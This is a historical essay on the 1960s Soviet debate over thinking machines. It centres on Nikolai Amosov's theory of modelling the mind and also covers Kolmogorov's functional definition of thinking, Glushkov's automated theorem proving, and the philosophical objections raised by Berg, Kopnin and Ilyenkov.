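# Nikolai Amosov in the Soviet debate over whether machines can think

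## The Soviet dispute over thinking machines in the 1960s

In the 1960s Soviet mathematicians, engineers and philosophers argued in print over whether a machine could think. Most of the debate took place under the name of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in organisms, machines and societies, which in the USSR also covered work on artificial intelligence. A few years earlier, Soviet reference books had called cybernetics a fraud. Nikolai Amosov (1913–2002), a heart surgeon in Kyiv who also ran a department of biocybernetics, took part in the debate and believed that thought could be modelled. Other participants included the mathematicians Andrei Kolmogorov in Moscow and Viktor Glushkov in Kyiv.

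### How cybernetics became respectable

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the field its name in his book *Cybernetics* (1948). Its central idea is a loop in which a controller sends signals to whatever it controls, receives signals about the actual state of that thing (feedback), and uses them to form its next commands. The signals carry very little energy but control a great deal of it. When a person reaches for a cup, the brain sends impulses to the muscles, and the eyes and muscles send back signals about the arm's position. In this view, a brain and an automatic regulator both transform information, though the brain follows far more complicated rules. This naturally raises the question of how much of a brain's work a machine could do.

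Soviet ideologists objected to this step. Pospelov and Fet (1998), two computer scientists who had lived through the events, collected the documents and memoirs in *Очерки истории информатики в России* ("Essays on the History of Computer Science in Russia"). Pospelov explains there that official Marxist philosophy treated the "higher forms" of matter as irreducible to the lower ones. Wiener had put animals, machines and economies under common laws, so librarians kept his book on the restricted shelves. In March 1950 contributors to *Voprosy filosofii* ("Problems of Philosophy"), the main Soviet philosophical journal, attacked mathematical logic. Attacks followed on physiologists who strayed from Ivan Pavlov's teaching and then, in 1953, on cybernetics.

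The 1953 attack "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?" appeared under the pseudonym "Materialist". "Materialist" welcomed fast computers for the long calculations engineers need to design bridges and tall buildings, but objected to drawing conclusions about the brain from them. John Young, a London professor, had described the brain as a giant computer with 15 billion cells, compared with 23,000 tubes in the largest machine at the time. "Materialist" thought it wrong to treat this as a difference of quantity, arguing that a machine regulates itself only through parts that people have designed, down to the smallest screw, and that human thought also depends on speech. Speech, Pavlov's "second signal system", lets people abstract and generalise from what their senses give them. "Materialist" also claimed that the cyberneticists had left consciousness out of their account because nobody could ascribe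 it to a machine.

The complaint that a machine may reproduce some results of thought without sharing its nature came with a good deal of abuse about technocrats who wanted to replace troublesome workers with mechanisms, and the 1954 edition of the *Short Philosophical Dictionary* defined cybernetics as a "reactionary pseudoscience". The abuse was out of date within two years, but people who had no wish to ban anything took up the complaint again in the 1960s.

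Cybernetics survived largely because the army needed computers. Anatoly Kitov, a military engineer, read Wiener in 1951 in the closed library of a design bureau that was building one of the first Soviet computers. He drafted a defence of the field, but the party officials whose permission he needed wanted to see support among scientists first, so he and the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov lectured at research institutes. In one of these lectures, in June 1954, Lyapunov discussed two tasks in which a machine would look intelligent, running the lifts in a tall building and, still hypothetically, proving theorems in plane geometry. He argued that in both tasks the programmer did the creative work. Pospelov remembered a seminar at Moscow University that year where the argument grew so heated that the participants had to take two long breaks.

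The article came out in *Voprosy filosofii* in August 1955. Sergei Sobolev, a mathematician who had worked on the atomic bomb, had joined Kitov and Lyapunov as an author to give it more weight. Flores (2022) published an English translation in *Soviet Cybernetics*. Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov compared a nerve cell to a relay, since both are either active or at rest. They also argued that a programmer can get a machine to behave as if it had a conditioned reflex, so that it responds more reliably as a signal is repeated and loses the response when the signal stops. But they wrote that machines "certainly never will replace the human brain", any more than an excavator replaces hands.

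Sobolev and his co-authors gave several reasons. The fine wiring of a brain is partly random, while the machines of the day could have no randomness in their circuits. A brain keeps working when individual cells die, but one bad contact among hundreds of thousands can stop a machine. Both of these are facts about the hardware of 1955. The remaining reason, which applied to machines of any kind, was that the brain develops itself without limit through creative work and that no machine will ever fully do so. They asserted this without arguing for it.

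The same issue contained "What Is Cybernetics?" by Ernst Kolman, a Czech philosopher then living in the USSR. A Czech translation, Kolman (1956), *Co je to kybernetika*, followed a year later. Kolman wrote in the style the journal's readers were used to, and Pospelov and Fet credit the article with winning over the people who had to judge the new science on ideological grounds. Everyone understood that articles in *Voprosy filosofii* expressed the official view. The dictionary's publishers dropped the hostile entry from their 1955 printing. Wiener's book appeared in Russian in 1958, with cuts. In 1959 the Academy of Sciences set up a council on cybernetics under Axel Berg, an admiral and radio engineer who had been a deputy minister of defence.

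So cybernetics came back on terms. Computers were tools for thinking, and people did the thinking. In 1961 Kolmogorov stopped observing those terms.

### Kolmogorov's "Automata and Life"

Kolmogorov was one of the most eminent mathematicians alive, best known for giving probability theory its axioms. He had written the article on cybernetics for the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia*. On 6 April 1961 he gave a lecture at Moscow University called "Automata and Life". A bibliography on math.ru dates the duplicated theses of the lecture to 1 March, so he had settled his wording weeks in advance. He meant the talk for staff and graduate students of the mathematics faculty, but so many others wanted to hear it that it became a public lecture. Tondl (1963), in *K diskusi o perspektivách kybernetiky* ("On the Discussion of the Prospects of Cybernetics"), a Czech survey of the debate, quotes him as placing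 himself among the "extremely daring cyberneticists", who saw no limit in principle to analysing life, including human consciousness, by cybernetic methods. Tondl also notes that Kolmogorov had earlier been something of a sceptic.

Later that year he condensed the argument into five theses for the popular magazine *Tekhnika – molodezhi* ("Technology for Youth") and copied them into a letter to Berg. In Kolmogorov (1961), *Письмо А. И. Бергу* ("Letter to A. I. Berg"), they run as follows, in paraphrase:

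1. Friedrich Engels defined life as a special form of existence of protein bodies. This was right as long as people dealt only with life on Earth. In an age of space travel they may meet things that have the important properties of living and even thinking beings but a different construction, so a more general definition has become a practical matter.
2. Electronics makes it possible to model life and thought very widely. The discrete, "arithmetical" working of computers is no serious restriction, because a system of very many such elements can acquire qualitatively new properties.
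3. If one defines "living" or "thinking" in a purely functional way, one has to admit that people could in principle create living and thinking beings artificially.
4. The real successes so far are considerably more modest than popular books and articles sometimes suggest. Writers on "self-teaching" automata, or on automata that can "compose" music and write verse, sometimes start from an extremely simplified idea of human mental activity, and of creative work in particular.
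5. Progress in understanding or modelling that activity can take nothing away from the value and beauty of what people create.

The case for artificial thinkers rests on the functional definition of thinking, which counts a system as thinking because of what it can do, whatever its material. Engels's definition names a substance, protein, so a metal machine fails it regardless of how the machine behaves. But if a visitor from another planet had no protein in its body and talked sensibly about physics, it would be odd to deny that it thinks merely because of its chemistry. The definition therefore has to mention something the visitor does, and Kolmogorov's example was the ability to discuss problems of modern science or literature reasonably. This criterion applies to a machine in the same way, and whether any machine could meet it is a question of fact. Kolmogorov saw nothing in the discrete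 working of computers to rule it out, so he concluded that a machine could in principle think.

Kolmogorov's thesis is conditional, and his letter did not show that one ought to define thinking by function. Someone who holds that thought requires a living brain, or conscious experience, can follow every step of his argument and still reject the definition. As Tondl pointed out, a person who says that a machine can think may mean only the end result of the process, or the result together with the whole substrate that produces it. Kolmogorov's conclusion is hard to resist on the first meaning but does not follow on the second.

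"In principle" also sets no date, so Kolmogorov could hold this view while warning that progress had been modest. He disagreed both with those who thought a thinking machine impossible and with those who wrote as if engineers had nearly built one. A program that strung together verses in 1961 was weak evidence of artificial creativity if its makers began with a crude notion of what a poet does. The functional definition sets a demanding standard, because discussing literature reasonably takes much more than producing a few lines that scan.

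The popular version of the lecture caused unease before it was printed. N. G. Rychkova had written it up for the magazine, and Berg sent Kolmogorov an inquiry about it, the text of which is unknown. Kolmogorov replied that the unease came from the theses themselves and not from any fault of Rychkova's. He found nothing criminal in her account, although the editors had vulgarised a few details. He intended to defend the theses in a more solid publication, but that would take time. Meanwhile, the editors had agreed to listen to Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, if he considered it quite impermissible for a popular account to come out first. Kolmogorov said he could not see why Keldysh would, since the ideas were hardly new and many people in the country shared them. The magazine published the piece in October and November 1961.

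Kolmogorov sent a copy of his letter to Lyapunov, Berg's deputy on the cybernetics council, with a covering note saying that he had second thoughts about including point 4, the cautious one about modest progress. He explained that he had written it for cyberneticists, as part of an internal discussion. He did not say what worried him, but Berg was the field's highest patron, and perhaps Kolmogorov did not want an admission of weakness to reach him. He let the claim about artificial thinking beings stand in the letter to Berg, who would deny in print the following year that machines could think.

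According to Tondl, the lecture met with great sympathy and very strong criticism, some of it from the engineers Ivan Artobolevsky and Aron Kobrinsky. The dispute up to this point was about whether thinking machines were possible, but a different group in Kyiv was trying to find out what they could make a machine do.

### Glushkov's position and his test of it

Viktor Glushkov (1923–1982) was an algebraist who had done notable work on Hilbert's fifth problem before he took charge of the Kyiv computing laboratory that grew into the Institute of Cybernetics. In a 1957 article, which Pospelov and Fet reprint, he was already treating parts of thought as an engineering task. He observed that computers reduce logic to arithmetic while the brain does roughly the reverse, which is why machines outperform people by much more at arithmetic than at reasoning. He suggested that if researchers could learn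 even a few of the main principles by which the brain works, especially how it forms concepts, they might build machines far better suited to logic.

Glushkov also considered whether machines could prove new mathematical theorems. He saw no obstacle in principle, but a proof broken into elementary steps is very long, and in any interesting case a blind search through the possible steps needs more trials than a machine can manage. A programmer would therefore have to supply a strategy that rules out the great majority of combinations in advance. This strategy would take the place of what people call mathematical intuition, though it could be cruder than a mathematician's because the machine can check the remaining cases so much faster. Allowing himself a little fantasy, Glushkov imagined a time when fruitful creative work in mathematics would be impossible without computers.

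Between 1962 and 1964 Glushkov turned to philosophical questions, with articles on "intelligent machines" and human mental activity, on the modelling of thought processes and on the nature of information models. Pikhorovych and Samarskyi (2022), in *Еволюція філософських та соціально-економічних поглядів академіка В. М. Глушкова*, a study of how his views developed, quote at length from "Thinking and Cybernetics". Glushkov used that title twice in 1963 and again for a 1966 pamphlet, and the study cites a later reprint, so the exact year of the quoted passage is uncertain. He wrote there that cybernetics was new in raising the question of modelling thought by technical means as well as explaining it, and of using the models in practice to automate mental work. He expected machines to take over a growing share of economic management and of the development of science. He even thought it conceivable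 that machines and programs would set tasks for themselves and for one another.

Glushkov accepted two limits on machines. He argued that future machines could not be wiser than humanity as a whole, because the collective human mind must always include whatever people have made to strengthen it. This is true only because he counted the machines as part of that collective mind, and it would hold even if a machine outdid every individual person. He also held that machines, however they develop, remain instruments as long as human society exists, and that people continue to choose the most general goals in remaking nature and developing society. This second limit has more content, but it concerns who should be or will be in charge and does not restrict what a machine can work out.

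Judging by these texts, Glushkov's view shifted. In 1957 he held that the human researcher directed the search and that success depended on skill in programming it. A few years later he thought machines might set problems of their own, and he reserved only the highest goals for people. Pikhorovych and Samarskyi also attribute to him the idea of "information immortality", that a computer could record a person's consciousness and keep it running after the person's death. This is a much larger claim than any about automating mental work. They consider it naive, along with his belief that consciousness is a function of the individual brain. He consistently disliked forecasts. In the late 1950s some scientists promised that machines would translate better than professionals within five years, and Glushkov later took some pride in having made no such prediction.

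Theorem proving was Glushkov's practical test. In *Evidence Algorithm and System for Automated Deduction*, a history of the programme by two of its members, Lyaletski and Verchinine (2010) report two motives that he told them. He wanted help in checking long, routine algebra, and he wanted to push the existing computers to the limit of their abilities. He reasoned that if a well-formalised theory has a few axioms that even a beginner finds obvious, their simple logical consequences are obvious too. When this process is repeated many times, a person soon loses the thread, but for a program that carries out the inferences, every result is as evident as the last. With heuristics, known lemmas and methods of proof added, the region of the "evident" may grow to include real theorems.

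In 1962 Glushkov published an analysis of some fairly simple proofs in group theory, the algebra of symmetries, and suggested that a fairly simple procedure could find them. A small team then read through proofs in textbooks and articles, picked out methods and rules of thumb "almost by feeling", as Lyaletski and Verchinine put it, and wrote a program for the Ural-1 computer. They first reported on the program in 1964. It proved, for example, that the centralizer *Z* of a subgroup *P* is a normal subgroup of the normalizer *N* of *P*. *Z* consists of the elements that commute with everything in *P*, and *N* of the elements *n* for which *nPn*⁻¹ = *P*. The main step of the proof is that, for *n* in *N* and *p* in *P*, the element *n*⁻¹*pn* lies in *P*, so any *z* in *Z* commutes with it, and therefore *nzn*⁻¹ commutes with *p*.

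A student would be expected to find this, and the program found it in a single branch of algebra, using tricks that people had taken from human proofs. This is slight evidence about thinking in general, but it supports the narrower claim of 1957 that a search strategy can partly replace intuition. Glushkov then moved closer to the goal of collaboration between people and machines. In a 1970 paper, which named the project "Evidence Algorithm", he wrote of "automated" rather than "automatic" proving, as he had earlier called it, and asked for a language close to ordinary mathematical prose in which a person and a machine could work on a proof together. In 1978 his colleagues publicly demonstrated a working system that checked a mathematical text sentence by sentence and prompted the user for help when it could not continue.

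### Amosov's question

Amosov worked at the same institute as Glushkov and came to the subject from surgery. He had degrees in medicine and engineering, received the Lenin Prize in 1961 for lung surgery, and in 1963 became the first surgeon in the Soviet Union to replace a mitral valve. From 1959 to 1990 he headed the department of biological cybernetics, where he and his colleagues studied how the heart regulates itself, tried out machine diagnosis of heart disease and built computer models of mental functions. He set out his theory in *Modelling of Thinking and the Mind* (1965) and also wrote for the general public in *The Thoughts and the Heart*, *Notes from the Future* and the later *Artificial Intelligence*. Kolmogorov had asked whether an artificial thinking being was possible in principle, and Glushkov had asked which kinds of mental work people could hand over to machines. Amosov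 wanted to know how a whole human mind works, including its feelings, wandering attention and reasoning, and he hoped to find out by building a model of one.

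## Amosov's argument that thought can be modelled

Amosov (1968), in *Моделирование сложных систем* ("Modelling of Complex Systems"), argued that illness, poor upbringing and war all happen because people do not know how to control complex systems such as the body, the mind and society. Engineers understood machines well enough to rebuild them from scratch, but doctors still disagreed about whether disease begins with the nerves, the glands, viruses or heredity. He thought that the human brain was too limited to understand such systems unaided and that computers might help. He therefore needed to explain what a brain does when it knows something.

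Amosov had formed the theory in 1964 and published it in his monograph the next year. According to a history of his department, *The "Bible" of the Biocybernetics Department*, the monograph's main idea was to model the whole brain of a person living in society. Amosov wanted to model memory, perception and learning together, though other researchers might take them separately. He also wanted to include feelings and the other people someone considers when deciding what to do.

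### The steps of the argument

Amosov defines a system as a set of elements whose connections let them work as a whole. Its program is the sequence of changes that its structure determines and outside influences trigger. In a reflex, for instance, the program is the order in which impulses pass along the nerves. A model is a system whose structure and function reflect those of another system in simplified form. A drawing of a heart reflects its structure, and an electrocardiogram reflects one of its functions. Information is what a model expresses about the system it represents. Amosov calls both the brain and the computer "modelling installations" because they can build and run models.

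Amosov did not number the steps of his argument, but it comes to this:

1. Laws of information govern complex systems, in addition to the laws of physics and chemistry.
2. A complex system can keep its program when different physical processes take over the job of carrying it out.
3. To know something is to have a model of it, and perceiving, feeling, attending and choosing are programs that build and use models.
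4. An installation made of other materials could therefore, in principle, run the programs of a mind.

Amosov gave a spoken order as an example of a law of information at work. A person who obeys one may carry out a long series of movements, even to the point of self-destruction. Amosov argued that the sequence of the air vibrations triggers this response, rather than the vibrations by themselves. The sequence has no physical nature of its own, although nobody could detect it without physical processes.

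This shows less than Amosov needed. A written order can have the same effect as a shouted one, so a message can change its carrier, but the same living person obeys in both cases. His conclusion requires that the recipient could also be made of a different material. To support this, he described life as a set of programs belonging to systems built mainly of proteins. He found it quite conceivable that an artificial system could have the same programs of movement, growth, response to stimuli and adaptation. This is close to Kolmogorov's functional definition. But Amosov had no example of such a system, and his argument applies to the mind only if the mind consists of programs. Most of his theory is an attempt to describe it that way.

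### From receptors to models

In Amosov's account, recognition starts in the receptor, which collects a portion of energy, holds it briefly, compares it with a fixed standard and sends a signal if the two match. He wrote that a light-sensitive ending at the back of the eye sends one nerve impulse for every ten quanta of light. The brain likewise holds a pattern of these signals, compares it with a stored standard and activates a new model if they match. The new model leaves out detail but covers more, and it can become material for a model at the next level up.

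He illustrated these levels of models with a small network. Eight receptors, *a* to *h*, make up the first level, and each is either active (1) or at rest (0). The second level contains models *A* to *H*, and the third contains models labelled with Greek letters. If something in view excites *a*, *b*, *d* and *f*, the receptors read 11010100. Receptors *a* and *b* excite *A*, while *d* and *f* excite *B*. *A* and *B* together then excite α, and this one active model stands for the whole picture.

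The network has two kinds of memory. Short-term memory is the activity itself, so the picture disappears when the activity dies down. Long-term memory is stored in the connections, which remain when every element is at rest and let α respond the next time the picture appears. Connections in the cortex become easier to pass with use and fade without it. If the same combination of models keeps recurring, the cortex forms a single higher model for it.

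Amosov explained sequences in a similar way, imagining one receptor and a clock. Second-level models each recognise a "word" of three successive states, such as 101 or 110, and a third-level model recognises 101 followed by 110. The opening of a familiar word is enough to excite the model of the whole word, so the animal can prepare for the rest before it happens. Amosov based all foresight on this mechanism.

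Amosov thought that real brains accept an approximate match. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that α responds whenever at least three of its four receptors are active. Then five patterns excite it (all four active, or any one inactive), and nobody can tell from α alone which of them occurred. Amosov considered this loss unavoidable. Eight two-state receptors can produce 256 pictures, and a human has billions of receptor cells, so no memory could hold every scene in full. Separate models of "qualities", such as strength and speed, make up for some of the loss. They let a listener take the same sentence differently when the speaker raises his voice.

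Up to this point, it is easy to accept that other materials could do what nerve cells do, because the rules for *A*, *B* and α do not depend on the material. Amosov noted that engineers could readily build simple automata of this kind.

### Feeling and attention

In a network like this, *A*, *B* and α are all active together, though *A* and *B* stand for parts of a picture and α for the whole. A richer scene would excite many more models, and an animal that responded to all of them could not act sensibly. Amosov therefore supposed that the cortex has an amplification and inhibition system, or SUT from its Russian initials, with a central station and a branching network. At each moment it strengthens the most active model and suppresses the others. He called this program attention. The suppressed models go on gathering information about less important matters, in case they become important.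 He used "the subconscious" to mean only this activity, not a separate region of the brain.

Amosov conjectured that the SUT existed because many active models would need to be kept in order. He did not report finding it in the brain. Even if something must keep the models in order, it need not be a single central mechanism.

A powerful outside stimulus or a feeling can make a model strong enough to win. In Amosov's theory, feelings are models of the body's condition and needs. Hunger comes "from below", from the body, while fear and anger can come "from above", from models of the outside world. An animal sees everything in front of it but recognises mainly what worries or interests it. Feelings also help to select a movement, because one image may be connected to several possible actions and the current feeling makes one of them easier to start. Amosov called feelings the SUT's source of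 "nervous energy". Since they are part of the control mechanism, a designer who left them out would have to replace them with something else.

### Consciousness and the choice of an action

Amosov said he deliberately called consciousness a program. Attention is its first stage, and animals with a cortex have it too. Humans have several more programs. In imagination, they disconnect from real stimuli and try things out on models first. They distinguish what is happening now from memories and guesses about the future. They also have models of "I" and "not-I", where "not-I" covers particular people, usually close ones, and society in general.

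These programs work together when a person decides what to do. Amosov's diagram of the process has three possible actions and two other people but no story or numbers, so those given here are only illustrative. A tired man comes home, and a neighbour asks for help with moving a wardrobe. He can refuse, help at once, or offer to help tomorrow. He imagines each action and registers how much pleasant and unpleasant feeling he expects. He then imagines each action from the standpoint of the neighbour and of his wife, who has dinner ready. Their imagined feelings arouse pleasant or unpleasant feelings in him, which he adds to those he expected for himself.

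| Action | His own feelings (pleasant / unpleasant) | Added by imagining the neighbour | Added by imagining his wife | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 6 / 1 | 0 / 5 | 2 / 0 | 8 / 6 |
| Help at once | 2 / 5 | 5 / 0 | 0 / 3 | 7 / 8 |
| Offer to help tomorrow | 4 / 2 | 3 / 1 | 2 / 0 | 9 / 3 |

If he considered only himself, he would refuse, because refusing brings the most pleasant and least unpleasant feeling in the first column. With the others included, offering to help tomorrow is best on both counts, so he makes that offer. Amosov added that a person can do all this without being aware of it, and that a higher level of consciousness means working through more such channels in parallel.

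The figures in the first column also depend on upbringing. Amosov fitted morality into the theory by arguing that long training can give a person feelings, such as a sense of duty, that overpower hunger or fear.

His rule was to take the action with the most pleasant and the least unpleasant feeling. This works in the case of the wardrobe, but not when one action would bring the most pleasure and another the least distress. A programmer would have to decide how much of one makes up for the other. Any computer of the time could have added up the table, but filling it in is harder because it requires models of the neighbour and the wife that are good enough to predict their feelings.

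### Creativity and machines "smarter" than their makers

In 1955 Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov had singled out creative work as something no machine would ever fully reproduce. Amosov described it as another program. In his account, a person creates by synthesising a new model in the cortex from ready-made, lower-level models, either by searching or by accident. The person can then "read out" the model in labour, turning it into a tool, a drawing or a text. Invented models can hold as firmly in the cortex as models of real things, which Amosov thought made both progress and myths possible.

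On this description a machine can create something, since it can combine elements. But most combinations are worthless, and a blind search among them runs into the same obstacle that Glushkov had seen in theorem proving. Amosov wrote of a "definite program of search" but didn't say what the program was, so calling creativity a program leaves the hardest part of the problem unsolved.

His claim that a model could become "smarter" than all its makers together does not depend on solving that problem. Scientists who studied separate parts of a system had always written separate descriptions, and an exceptional person had to combine them all mentally to see how the parts worked together. With computers, each scientist could write a program for one part, and the group could join the programs into a working model that runs without anyone having to picture how the parts interact. For example, specialists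 on the heart, the lungs, the liver and the hormones each know their own subject well, but none of them can work out mentally how all the organs will affect one another over the next hour. The joint model can compute this, and it may behave in a way that none of them expected.

"Smarter" here means that researchers can discover new phenomena on the model that would otherwise escape them. Later in the booklet Amosov used the word differently, saying that a smarter system contains more models and more of the high levels of meaning. A joint model of the body could easily be smarter only in the first sense, because it may reveal unexpected facts about blood pressure without having any general concepts. The earlier claim is convincing, but it would also be true of a good program for calculating the stresses in a bridge, and it gives no reason to say that the program thinks. But Amosov at least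 compared the model with the people who built it, whereas Glushkov had counted the machines on the human side.

He went much further in a table that sorts complex systems into four classes:

| Class | Structure | Code for information | New quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | Rigid, made of proteins and other complex molecules | Chemical | Change through mutation |
| Complex organism with a cerebral cortex | Rigid, made of cells | Chemical, with nerve impulses added; movements outwardly | Limited self-organisation, through conditioned connections in the cortex |
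| Human society | Flexible, made of people, models and things | Models and things | Greater self-organisation, through creativity and the making of things |
| Hypothetical system of "machines", or artificial modelling installations | Flexible and without limits, made of artificial elements | Various | Unlimited self-organisation and spread |

He used "self-organisation" to mean that a system forms new connections and takes in new elements. Machines come after society in the table, so he was imagining something well beyond an artificial person. But he was speculating about where a trend might lead, and he added that this last type might never come about. The machines in the table would have unlimited self-organisation, which he said, when discussing electronic models, was extremely difficult to model.

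He became more confident in the following years. In *Intelligent Behaviour Systems Based on Semantic Networks*, Amosov, Kasatkin and colleagues (1973) recast the main psychological programs, including planning, making decisions and forming complex concepts, as networks of linked meanings. In *Modeling of intelligence*, Amosov (1974) expected that people would fairly soon build models "isomorphic to the algorithmic structure of human intelligence", meaning that the models' steps would correspond to those of human thought. He expected such models to eventually surpass human intelligence.

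### Does a model of thinking think?

Amosov accepted that a model always simplifies, so it never has all the programs of its original. Only an exact copy would, and he doubted that anyone could copy even a single cell. A modeller therefore has to choose a few levels of the original and ignore the rest. A model of the circulation in a patient with a faulty heart valve can leave out the molecules in the cells, but a model of cancer has to include them because the disease begins there. In modelling thought, Amosov chose the level of networks and mostly left out the chemistry of the nerve cell. He offered this as a hypothesis, to test by comparing the model's behaviour with a person's.

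Amosov expected machines to share some human failings. Any system that extracts information selects and distorts it, so a machine's view is also limited and subjective. He hoped that machines would at least not get carried away by their own ideas, as people do, but then doubted even this, because a complex model has to learn and so will change its initial programs. He thought people could regulate the learning.

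Even if a program can pass unchanged from one material to another, it does not follow that a simplified model of thinking thinks. The simplified model lacks some of the original's programs, and thinking might depend on them.

Only some models carry out the process they represent. Amosov mentioned electronic models of the heart and blood vessels. Such a model may reproduce the workings of the circulation very accurately, but it moves no blood, whereas a model of an adding machine really adds. If thinking consists of building and using models, as Amosov believed, then it is more like adding. A working model of his recognition network recognises patterns, which is all the network itself does, and a program that compares expected outcomes and picks one has made a choice of a sort.

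Feelings are harder to model. In Amosov's theory, hunger signals the body's needs to the brain. A computer can store a quantity labelled "hunger" and vary it, but the quantity does not represent a need unless the machine has something like a body to maintain.

Amosov's own plan for an "artificial intellect" was to reproduce the brain's processing of meaning, but not of emotion. He said that it would not yet be a model of a full personality, with programs of creativity and will. He wanted it to take over much of the work of processing scientific literature, which was growing rapidly. But in his theory feelings direct attention and decide between actions, so an intellect without them would need people to tell it what was important. If it could discuss the literature intelligently, it would be thinking by Kolmogorov's definition, though in Amosov's theory it would be one part of a mind.

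In the collection *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected*, Berg, Kolman and Pekelis (1968) wrote that no cyberneticist or mathematician could yet prove that an artificial thinking being was possible. They confined cybernetics to how organisms and machines process information and left out the special biochemistry of living things. Amosov held that consciousness is itself a way of processing information, so he had to account for it too. He described in some detail what a program for consciousness would do, but he did not show that a system running it would have everything people mean by consciousness.

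## The objections to thinking machines and the replies

Amosov's critics all thought that something essential would be missing from an artificial mind, but they disagreed about what. Amosov does not seem to have answered any of them by name, so his side of the argument has to be inferred from his theory. Most of the direct replies came from other people.

### Living nerve cells

In 1962 Berg, the head of the cybernetics council, wrote that machines "do not think and never will think", a passage quoted in the commentary to *Письмо А. И. Бергу*. He added that only combinations of living nerve cells, forming the human brain, can think. The collection *The Possible and the Impossible in Cybernetics* (1963) opened with Kolmogorov's theses and closed with an article by Berg.

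Berg had some reason for his view, since every known thinker had a brain made of nerve cells. *Machine and Thought*, a 1960 book by Rovensky, Uemov and Uemova, gives a fuller version of the argument. It argues that to build a machine that works as a brain does, engineers would need a material with the brain's properties, which means highly organised proteins rather than vacuum tubes or semiconductors. Material does sometimes limit what a thing can do. A saw has to be hard, so it can't be made of butter, but it can be made of more than one metal. In his statement, Berg named no property of nerve cells that thinking requires in the way that sawing requires hardness.

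Borshchev, Rokhlin and Ul'in (1961), in *Some Philosophical Problems of Cybernetics*, had already replied to a similar argument by another critic, Andryushchenko. They said that tying consciousness to life as we know it was the mistake of "geocentricity", which Engels had criticised, and that some other highly organised system might reach the same result. Citing Engels was useful here because the protein definition of life was also his.

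Pavel Kopnin, a philosopher who published in Kyiv, did not believe in thinking machines either, but he rejected the argument from protein. In *Theory of knowledge and cybernetics*, Kopnin (1964) remarked that a protein axe would hardly chop better than a steel one. He doubted that a computer with nerve cells in place of tubes would work better than an ordinary one. He could even imagine a rational being that thought using matter organised in some other way.

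Amosov's theory leads to the same conclusion, though neither he nor the others had an example. By 1968 Berg, with Kolman and Pekelis, claimed only that nobody could yet prove the possibility, which is much weaker than "never" and was fair at the time.

### Higher and lower forms of matter

Official doctrine held that higher forms of matter cannot be reduced to lower ones, which counted against thinking machines as it had against Wiener. The official ranking ran from mechanical motion up to society, with thought near the top and electrical circuits far below it. Engels had expected scientists to "reduce" thought one day to molecular and chemical movements in the brain, but he asked whether that would exhaust its essence.

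Kopnin argued that Pythagoras could not have stated Gödel's theorem because the mathematics of the sixth century BC had not reached the problem, not because Pythagoras had less ability than Gödel. In the same way, he believed that nobody before Marx knew the laws by which society develops, although earlier thinkers had brains of the same physical and chemical structure. One can reject his opinion of Marx and still accept that a complete chemistry of the brain would not explain why people in one century have a thought that people in another do not.

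But this is a limit on explanation, and it applies to machines as well. Someone who knows everything about a computer's tubes still needs to know the tax law to explain why its payroll program deducts tax at a particular rate, even though the program runs on those tubes. So even if thought is irreducible in this sense, engineers might still be able to build something that thinks.

Amosov held that information has its own separate laws, so he was not trying to reduce thought to chemistry. Kolmogorov was not either. His point that very large systems can have new qualities is close to the official doctrine that changes in quantity turn into changes in quality. Kopnin himself accepted part of what their argument needed. He wrote that a smell becomes a signal of food in the same way as the holes in a machine's tape become signals. Both are physical properties that carry information only inside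 a system organised to use them.

The objection had also lost some authority by the time Amosov's book came out. The physiologist Bernstein had started a long discussion of Pavlov's teaching in *Voprosy filosofii*. According to *The “Bible” of the Biocybernetics Department*, the traditional physiologists suffered a considerable though incomplete defeat, which weakened the thesis that the higher functions of the brain cannot be reduced to the lower ones. Kopnin's examples did not depend on this thesis, because they were about history and society.

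### Thinking as a social activity

Kopnin quoted Kolmogorov's statement about artificial thinking beings and regretted that Soviet specialists as well as "bourgeois" ones were inclined to such views. He thought they had failed to ask who does the thinking. His answer was that human society does, and that an individual thinks only as a member of it, with a language, tools and problems that other people have handed down.

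Kopnin supported this with stories of children raised by wolves, who had human bodies but neither speech nor thought. He acknowledged that some biologists doubted the stories, but said that a thought experiment would lead to the same conclusion. This is weak, because imagining such a child cannot show how it would turn out. In his other, better thought experiment, a laboratory produces a substance identical to nerve cells and builds a machine from it. Kopnin was certain that the machine would not think, since it would have the right matter but no social development. A contributor to the 1963 collection had written that people cannot think without a brain but can create a brain that will think without people. Kopnin accepted the first half and called the second mystical.

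Kopnin and Kolmogorov both wondered how space travellers would recognise thinking beings. Kopnin took the problem from a novel by the French writer Vercors, in which explorers find ape-like creatures called tropis. The hero has killed a young one, and whether he is a murderer depends on whether tropis are people, which anatomy cannot settle. Kolmogorov would have tried a conversation, while Kopnin would have looked for a society whose members transform nature by their work. A civilisation of visitors would probably pass both tests, but a single machine that talked well about literature would pass only Kolmogorov's.

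The Moscow philosopher Evald Ilyenkov went further in the essay "Machine and Man, Cybernetics and Philosophy", which he published with Arsenyev and Davydov in 1966, and he returned to the subject several times. According to Chukhrov (2020), in *The philosophical disability of reason*, Ilyenkov held that consciousness is not individual. He saw the brain as a secondary organ for it and believed that thinking takes in the body, the senses, practical activity and other people of all generations and places. On this view, engineers who wanted to create an artificial mind would have to create a whole civilisation of machines, independent of the human one.

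Ilyenkov and his allies drew evidence from the teaching of deaf-blind children. Mikhailov's *The Riddle of the Self*, written or revised in 1975 or later, describes the methods of Ivan Sokolyansky and his pupil Alexander Meshcheryakov. Meshcheryakov worked with a boarding school at Zagorsk for children who were deaf-blind from birth or early childhood. He reported that without special teaching such a child might spend years in the corner of a room and never learn to walk or to eat in a human way. Attempts to send the children coded information through their remaining senses failed. Instead, teacher and child used their hands together to find a spoon, scoop up food and carry it to the mouth. Through this shared movement the child came to notice the spoon as an object separate from the movement, and it became a first means of contact with another person.

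Four of the pupils later became students. One of them, Alexander Suvorov, graduated from Moscow University and defended a dissertation in psychology. When someone in an audience asked how his mind could have developed without sight and hearing, he answered, in Chukhrov's translation, that "we see and hear by the eyes of all our friends".

These results are good evidence that a human brain needs other people to develop a mind. They do not show that the brain is secondary, since every pupil had one. Mikhailov's first example, the writer Olga Skorokhodova, lost her sight and hearing only at five, after several years of seeing people and hearing them talk. Nobody at Zagorsk tested whether a machine could learn through shared activity, and if anything, Meshcheryakov's method suggests how an engineer might begin to try this.

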